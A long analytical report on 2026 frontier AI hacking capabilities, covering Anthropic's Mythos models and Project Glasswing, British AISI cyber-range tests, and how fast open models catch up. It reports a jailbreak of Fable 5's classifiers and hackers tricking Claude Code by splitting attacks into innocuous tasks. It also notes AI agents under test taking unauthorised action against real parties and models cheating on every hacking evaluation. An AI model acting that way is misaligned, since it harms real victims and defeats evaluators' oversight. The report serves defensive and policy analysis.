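Anthropic had no reliable way to stop customers from using the model for attacks, and it expected other developers to have similar models soon. Its testers were most concerned that Mythos Preview could turn a flaw into a complete attack, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own code and in widely used open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June it announced in *Expanding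 Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join.

The searches were cheap by the standards of professional security work. Carlini and colleagues ran the model on OpenBSD a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and found the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

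### The public release in June

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company went from believing that no existing safeguards were good enough to selling a public version.

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but has different safeguards. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on the same day for Glasswing members, as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5, and when a request appears to concern hacking, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifiers also cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic set them to be cautious, so they catch some harmless requests too. Outside hackers who were offered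 a reward spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help, but British government testers made progress towards one.

Three days after the release, the American government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models.

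The government had acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested on the same material could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If so, the bypass did not unlock the abilities that made the new model unusual. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a permanent programme with three tiers of access for security professionals.

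### Finding a flaw is not the same as exploiting it

Once someone has found a flaw in a program, building an exploit means working out how to make the program go wrong in a way that is useful to an attacker, often despite several layers of protection. Many flaws are never turned into exploits. Carlini and colleagues thought the old flaw in the video software would be hard to exploit. In another case, the model found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart but could not turn it into a working attack.

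An attacker has to find a flaw and exploit it, but a defender can do a lot just by finding flaws, because they can fix a flaw without proving that it is exploitable. A model that was much better at finding flaws but no better at exploiting them would therefore mostly help defenders, at least those who could fix flaws quickly.

Mythos Preview improved most clearly at exploiting software flaws. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had described its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had made several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code, and had succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment, a difference that is unlikely to be due to luck. The exploits worked on that component alone, which is easier than attacking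 the whole browser, and Firefox's developers had already fixed the flaws in the next version.

In a second test, the improvement was greatest in the most serious attacks. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst failure it could cause on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 failures in the two mildest grades, while Mythos Preview caused 595, a little more than twice as many. At the top grade, where the attacker takes complete control of the program's behaviour, Opus 4.6 had no successes and Mythos Preview had ten. This looks like the bottleneck in the 32-step attack, where one missing step made every attempt fail.

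Mythos Preview also let people without formal security training produce exploits. Anthropic engineers with no such training asked the model to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This is an anecdote from the company's own staff, with no comparison group, so it doesn't measure how much the model helps novices.

### How far above the trend it was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, is an outside review of the public evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits. No model had taken all of them, and they differed greatly in difficulty, so a simple average would have been meaningless. Epoch adapted the method behind its general index of AI capabilities, which puts models and tests on a common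 scale. In the general method, each model has an ability *C*, and each test has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

and a computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

The formula also shows how much of the gain nearly saturated tests could hide. If the slope is 1, a model that improves by one unit goes from 50 to 73 per cent on a test at its original level, but only from 95 to 98 per cent on a test three units easier. Many early comparisons used easy tests. Two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, came out later and separated the models much more clearly.

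On the combined index, the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing members received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. On the old trend, a model that good would have arrived in about November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some observers had concluded that the two models were equal. One reason, Epoch found, was that some of the first tests of Mythos Preview used an earlier internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5.

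The seven-month estimate depends on Epoch's choices and on sources that are not all independent. Much of the gain came from four sets of tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the British government's simulated attacks, and a set of financial programs that Anthropic had put together. Anthropic had also supported the development of ExploitGym and ExploitBench. Epoch took many scores from developers' own publications, and the tests allowed different numbers of attempts. Epoch also had to estimate the highest possible score on ExploitGym, because many of its 898 flaws probably can't be exploited in the way the test requires. It used a ceiling of 65 per cent and found that any ceiling of 50 per cent or more gave similar results.

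There was still a jump. British testers, who are independent of Anthropic, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of their simulated attacks, and the security company XBOW also reported a large improvement on its private test of attacks on websites. The width of the interval matters more, because three months ahead of trend would have been a modest surprise, about the same as GPT-5.5, while thirteen months would have upset almost anyone's plans.

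### Whether it was also much better at finding flaws

Epoch was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws, because no unsaturated benchmark measured that skill alone. It looked instead at public records of flaws rated high or critical at 21 organisations. The number of these flaws was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. The rise coincided with the model's release, and more records were likely to follow, since flaws are often published after a delay.

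Funding to search for flaws arrived at the same time as the model. Glasswing members had up to $100 million of free use, and OpenAI was paying for a similar programme called Daybreak. Organisations that search much harder will find more flaws with any decent tool. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give an older model the same budget and code and compare the results.

Tests on the Firefox browser come closest to such a comparison. Its developer, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). But Anthropic does not say whether Mozilla searched equally hard both times. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

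By contrast, Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than the AI tools that had already searched curl's code. Curl is a widely used program for transferring data, and its code is among the most heavily audited in the world. Mythos Preview produced five findings, but only one was a real security flaw, and it was minor. Epoch concludes that earlier AI systems were already very good at finding flaws. Another explanation is that curl may have had so few flaws left that even a far better tool would have found little. Curl alone doesn't provide enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

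AISLE, a security start-up, found that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This weakens the claim that only a frontier model could recognise them. Still, recognising a flaw is much easier than finding it in a large program when nobody knows whether it is there.

Epoch thinks the practical gain may be that people spend less time checking reported flaws. Mythos Preview produced fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered, partly because it could try to exploit what it found. This could help a small team of maintainers as much as finding more flaws would.

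### The sceptics' case

The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he calls the launch a "fantastic PR move" and complains that journalists repeated the company's claims uncritically. He is also suspicious that so few of the flaws have been fixed, and objects that Anthropic is asking outsiders to trust it without releasing the details.

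More than 100 security experts and executives made a similar point when they asked the government to lift its June restrictions. Their letter called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Many of the signatories regularly used other models for security audits. They wanted access to the product, so they had some reason to play down how unusual it was, while Anthropic had a commercial reason to emphasize it.

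Epoch's review found Mythos Preview clearly ahead of every model then available for comparison at developing exploits, which contradicts the sceptics. Its evidence on finding flaws still leaves them good reason for doubt. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is fair, but Anthropic could hardly publish the details of unfixed flaws without helping attackers, so it published a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding instead. Once a flaw is fixed and its details are published, anyone can check them against the fingerprint, so the company can't invent past discoveries afterwards. The fingerprints do not show that a finding is serious, or even real.

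Early figures overstated how accurately the model rated the seriousness of flaws. By April, outside experts hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its rating in 89 per cent of cases. By late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical, and judged that 91 per cent of them were real but only 62 per cent of them were that serious. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck then compared the model's ratings with those of the software's maintainers in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The model rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. The maintainers may know better than the model whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, but they may also be reluctant to call their own mistakes critical.

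Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger listed only 202, and that more findings had been withdrawn or marked as duplicates than fixed. He has doubts about this project's record but still considers AI very useful for finding flaws.

### How quickly people have fixed the flaws

Anthropic said in its initial update that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in the first weeks. Fixing them was much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious open-source flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

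Anthropic gave three explanations. It was early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, some patches appear without an announcement, and maintainers were already overloaded. If the first explanation had been the main one, the proportion patched would have risen sharply over the summer. Anthropic's public count for open-source software showed no such rise by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

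| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The numbers cover flaws of every severity, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some of those will be false alarms. The figure for confirmed flaws includes duplicates and problems that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws. If all 629 patches came after the April launch, maintainers patched about 21 flaws a week. At that rate, they would need about four years to clear the reported flaws still open.

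Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster. Customers using one of Anthropic's publicly available models patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and the security company Palo Alto Networks shipped over five times as many patches as usual in one release. The backlog is worst for widely used software with few paid maintainers.

Software remains at risk after a patch is released, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw in the old version before users install the new one. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call this period the "patch gap", and point out that a large share of real harm comes from flaws that are already public. A model that builds exploits quickly makes the gap more dangerous. Releasing a large number of patches therefore makes software safer, but may leave organisations that are slow to install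 them worse off for a while.

Carlini and colleagues expect these models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare them to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to make it fail. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they have since become a standard tool for defenders. The comparison is reassuring about the possible long-run outcome, but it is little help in predicting how long the transition will take, and Carlini and colleagues think that period may be tumultuous.

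### What attackers have done

The wave of attacks that some people feared had not shown up in the figures for the first half of 2026. VulnCheck (2026) identified 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same as the rate for all flaws in those six months. Of the Glasswing findings, 126 had entered the public catalogue of flaws, and attackers had exploited one of them. By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited about 1 per cent of the flaws catalogued that year (VulnCheck, 2026).

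These numbers are reassuring but limited. They show that attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws found by AI than other flaws, but they don't measure how often attackers used AI themselves, and they leave out attacks that nobody has noticed. If attackers exploit the same share of known flaws while the number of known flaws triples, the number they exploit triples too. For most of this period, only a few selected organisations had access to Mythos Preview, so the figures are little help in predicting what would happen if anyone could use such a model without safeguards.

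Attackers were using AI well before Mythos. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers broke the operation into tasks that looked harmless and told the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so the hackers could not simply trust its results.

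The group relied mostly on widely available hacking tools and had little need for new exploits. AI provided the labour that let one small team attack many organisations at once. A test of exploit building would have given little warning of this campaign, and a model could become more useful to spies without scoring higher on Epoch's index. This account comes from Anthropic, which could see how the attackers used its model but knew less about what they did elsewhere.

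### Who in government knew, and when

Anthropic was already talking to American officials about the model's hacking abilities when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The company briefed both the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American power plants, banks and other critical services. Two weeks after the announcement, CISA still could not use the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI was reportedly trying it out, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, was using it.

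By 1 May, the NSA had reportedly tested the model on Microsoft software and been impressed by its speed (Curry, 2026, *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*). From about late April, Anthropic also worked with the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies while the administration prepared its order of 2 June on testing new models before release. Parts of the government therefore had weeks or months to study the model before a version reached the public. According to the April accounts, though, they appear to have depended on Anthropic for access and for much of what they knew, and the agency with the widest responsibility for civilian defence was still waiting for access.

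At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner argued for compulsory testing of new models. Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

An official later confirmed part of the story anonymously to the Associated Press, saying that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested the model on highly sensitive government systems and that it had found certain flaws within hours. The official added that the model could not necessarily exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

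That caveat matters because finding a flaw in a system is different from breaking into it. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner's remark in *The Economist*, warned against taking it literally. In Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, he says the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and that he should have added caveats. This was an authorised test, not an outside attack as some people on social media had assumed. The public evidence supports the claim that Mythos quickly found flaws in classified systems, but not that it took control of almost all of those systems.

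On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months, not years. The agencies urge organisations to cut unnecessary connections to their systems, install patches faster, replace unsupported software, restrict access and rehearse their response to a break-in. They acknowledge that none of this advice is new. The statement names no model and gives no test results, so it shows how worried the agencies were, but not what any particular model could do. The acting director of CISA, which had been unable to use Mythos Preview two months earlier, was one of the six officials who signed it.

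## Britain's hacking tests and the speed at which open models catch up

The Five Eyes warning gave no test results, but Britain, one of the governments behind it, publishes many. It has tracked the hacking ability of frontier models since 2023, when it set up an institute to test them. The institute's aim, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to make sure that the country and the world were "not caught off guard by progress at the frontier of AI". Now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), it relies on voluntary agreements with developers for early access to their models. Its results are still the fullest public record of a government trying to anticipate jumps in capability.

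AISI measures hacking ability with short tasks, time horizons and cyber ranges. The short tasks test single skills, and AISI works out each model's time horizon from the results. Cyber ranges are simulated networks where an attack can run safely from start to finish, and they test whether a model can combine its skills.

### Short tasks

In a short task, the model must break into one target and retrieve a hidden "flag", which lets a computer mark the attempt. Hackers have long trained on such exercises, called capture the flag. AISI's tasks cover finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and reverse engineering (taking a finished program apart to see how it works).

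AISI groups the tasks by the expertise normally needed to solve them. The set it uses for comparisons with older models has 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices with one to three years of experience, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. In recent tests, each model gets five attempts at every task.

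The best models of 2023 could manage AISI's apprentice-level tasks, and no model completed an expert-level one before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The levels make progress easy to follow, because each generation of models has been able to complete some tasks but not others. But there are only eight expert tasks, so they can measure little further improvement. A model that has every skill may also fail to use them in the right order over many hours, as an intruder in a real company's network would have to.

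### From scores to a time horizon

To calculate a time horizon, AISI first establishes how long each task takes a human expert. It timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that was 16 minutes, so it should complete four in five hacking tasks that take an expert that long, provided they resemble AISI's. The time the model itself takes isn't counted. To get a doubling time, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models of each period.

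The November 2025 estimate of an eight-month doubling time implies that the horizon grows a little less than threefold in a year, while the February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months implies almost sixfold growth. That is a big difference for anyone planning defences. Starting from 16 minutes, models need about five doublings to reach an eight-hour working day, which would take more than three years at the November rate and just under two at the February rate.

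The February estimate looked fairly robust. When AISI left out any one model, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's tests of general software work implied 4.2 months over the same period. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did far better than either of AISI's estimates implied. AISI had never presented its curve as a prediction, but officials trying to anticipate AI progress have to extrapolate from some trend, and this was one of the best available.

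### Running out of long tasks

AISI could not tell how far above the trend the two models were, because its tasks were too short. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI probably has so few long tasks because timing one person on such a task takes at least a day of a skilled professional's work, and a reliable average requires several people per task.

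Perfect results on six tasks are compatible with either a modest horizon or a very long one. If a model could solve 80 per cent of all tasks of this length, and AISI had picked its six at random, the chance that the model could solve all six would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. So Mythos Preview's horizon might be only a little over eight hours, or it might be several days.

AISI would have become unable to measure the models' horizons sooner if it had let them work at full strength. It allows them 2.5 million tokens per task and connects them to their tools with simple software. The token cap makes scores comparable and keeps success rates low enough to calculate a horizon. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth long task every time as well, and scores across the set rose too high for AISI to calculate one. On its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and it expects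 that recent models would do even better with more.

An attacker has no such cap. The capped horizon is useful for comparing models, although it probably understates the abilities of the newest ones most. It is a poor guide to what a well-funded hacker could do with any of them.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. An AI model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

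In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its success was partly foreseeable from the step counts, because Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. That rise alone is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the later version also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure didn't show whether it could handle the industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

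Both ranges were easier than most real targets because they had no defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models, and began building harder ones.

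### Zero Energy

The hardest of the new ranges, Zero Energy, imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on protecting their networks, reviewed the design. The builders had left a weak route for the model to find in the earlier ranges, but they left none in Zero Energy, so any way through would be one they had missed. They also followed many recommended security practices.

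AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests of three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

The newer Astra model also needed less time and money to break in. The median for its successful runs was 15.4 hours and $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The five hours in the title refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50. Some reports compare those five hours with the five months it took to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) argues that this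 compares building a test with passing it, and that the interesting comparison is between AI and human attackers.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on this range are much stronger evidence than the results on The Last Ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate starts at about 74 per cent. The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on The Last Ones, which gives an interval of about 7 to 65 per cent.

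AISI was particularly struck that the two Astra models got through by doing what it called "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of work on its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI had already raised its forecasts several times during the year.

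The test's design may explain part of the surprise. A network with no planted route has no set list of steps to count, so it is harder to tell when a model is close to succeeding. AISI also acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The real gain between July and the autumn may therefore be smaller than the change from no successes to success in every attempt suggests.

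### What the Zero Energy test left out

AISI tested the models with their hacking safeguards switched off. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested. It offers a more permissive version only to approved security professionals and monitors how they use it. The test therefore indicates what could happen if somebody got round the safeguards, stole the model or published an equally capable one, but not what a member of the public could do with the released model.

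Zero Energy also had no team watching for intruders and responding to them, only automatic security controls. In a real company, such a team might catch an attacker long before the fifteenth hour. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. The average score rose from 94 to 100 per cent on simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51 to 52 per cent on evading detection. If that pattern holds outside Irregular's tests, the new model is better at breaking in but little better at hiding, and monitoring is one of the defences it has weakened least.

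AISI also misconfigured the range, so the models started with more access to internal systems than it had planned, though they still had no login details. The result is therefore evidence about what a model can do once it is partly inside the network, but leaves open whether it could have got in from the internet. This matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones, because attacks there also start inside the network. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI will test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside.

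Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right for this network, but the models may do worse on a network that someone is monitoring.

The same uncertainty affects the threshold in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, without human help, it can build working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, and AISI considers the Zero Energy result good support for it. Irregular, however, saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be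 correct, since a network that follows many good practices may still have gaps. But the rating depends on how secure a target must be to count as hardened, which the definition doesn't specify.

### How much notice the tests gave

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its own safety assessment of the model on 17 November, around the time of the launch, and AISI published its results two weeks later. The government therefore knew what the model could do a few days before customers got it, while everyone else found out about Zero Energy afterwards. That is enough time to brief ministers and draft advice, but hardly enough for a hospital or a water company to change anything.

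The NCSC published its advice on the same day as the results, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, by Peter Haigh. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risk, expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. The Five Eyes agencies had given much the same advice in June, without this test result to support it.

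In the summer of 2026, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after finding that AI agents under test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The pause temporarily reduced Britain's ability to give warning, in a year when models were already improving faster than the institute had forecast.

Models also cheat, which is a more routine difficulty. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that passes by exploiting a fault in the test may not have the skill the test is supposed to measure, so evaluators have to read through what it did before they trust the score. When runs last 15 or 40 hours, there is a lot to read, and this takes up some of the few days available before a release.

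### How far behind open models are

When AISI finds a new ability in one of the best closed models, it can also estimate when an open-weight model will have it. The developer of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban customers, but it permanently loses those options once it publishes the model's parameters.

AISI measures the lag by taking a new open model, finding the closed model that performed about as well, and counting the months between their release dates. In 2025 the lag was usually 6 to 10 months. By July 2026 it had fallen to 4 to 7 months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) covers a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

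| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Three new cyber ranges | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months, or 5 to the publication of its parameters |

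The lag depends on the test. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled, and AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that range than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

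A few months' lag means more when progress is fast. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a model that is four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the frontier model can, and one that is seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. That is a real handicap, but a determined attacker can make up for some of it with repetition. At advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could try about 70 times with DeepSeek. A model that succeeded once in a hundred independent tries would then have an even chance of at least one success. (Repetition is no help if the model always gets stuck at the same step, and 70 attempts on a real network would be hard to miss.)

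Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most important case because it is the first open model to match the class of model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release in April. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had seemed well short of that. In July, AISI and its American counterpart concluded in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 trailed the leading American models. It scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 for the top American models, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro three months later.

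The finding that Kimi matched Mythos 5 rests on few successes. On a range called Doing Life, Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, and Mythos 5 came close but did not finish. Neither model solved Zero Energy, so that result doesn't show which is closer to solving it. With so few completed attacks, either model could be considerably better than the other. As before, there were no human defenders.

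How Kimi can be used matters more to defenders than its exact ranking. It refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify or trick it. Each successful attack cost about $42. Anyone with suitable computers can run the model privately, where no company can see what they do.

### A forecast that held

On 4 June, six months before AISI published the Kimi results, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). On that estimate, an open model with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview, which was announced in April, would appear between September and November. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its parameters in November.

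This is only one successful prediction, and AISI had cautioned in July that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. By contrast, AISI expected the Zero Energy range to last, but the first strong models solved it. It is easier to predict that other developers will reproduce an ability than to predict when it will first appear, because somebody has already shown that it is possible and several companies are then working towards it with similar methods.

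If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open model that can solve Zero Energy would arrive between about March and June 2027. It might arrive sooner, because GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor could also solve Zero Energy. The NCSC expects that at some point in 2027, open models will match the best closed models of December 2026.

The wait could be shorter than any past lag if a leading company openly released its best model or if thieves stole one. Some attackers don't need to wait. In 2025, suspected Chinese state hackers tricked Claude Code into doing most of their work. The lag is a rough estimate of when an ability will be available to everyone without safeguards, and the most capable attackers may have it well before then.

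### What defenders can do in the meantime

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without restrictions. The argument for using this time to adapt is that nobody can recall an open model, so restricting a closed model only delays the day when everyone has its abilities. The delay helps only to the extent that defenders use it to prepare. A government could also try to lengthen the lag by discouraging the release of dangerous open models, but private hosting, safety research and freedom from a single supplier all depend on open models. AISI knows of no method that makes releasing a highly capable open model safe, although it thinks combining careful training, auditing and access controls could reduce the risk.

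Organisations can do some of the work within a few months. They can check which of their systems can be reached from the internet and disconnect those that needn't be. They can restrict who has access to what, keep proper logs, and practise installing urgent patches quickly. They can also use frontier models to look for their own weaknesses, as AISI's engineers did when they searched the institute's research platform for configuration mistakes. A team of specialists missed the misconfiguration in Zero Energy, so ordinary companies probably have plenty to find.

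Limited access to the best models weakens the argument for adapting. AISI counts the lag from a closed model's release, but at first only members of Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview, and the public version released in June passed most questions about hacking to a weaker model. About seven months passed between the April announcement and the publication of Kimi's parameters. A small company or town council had very little of that time to prepare with the best tools, though it could benefit when others found and fixed flaws.

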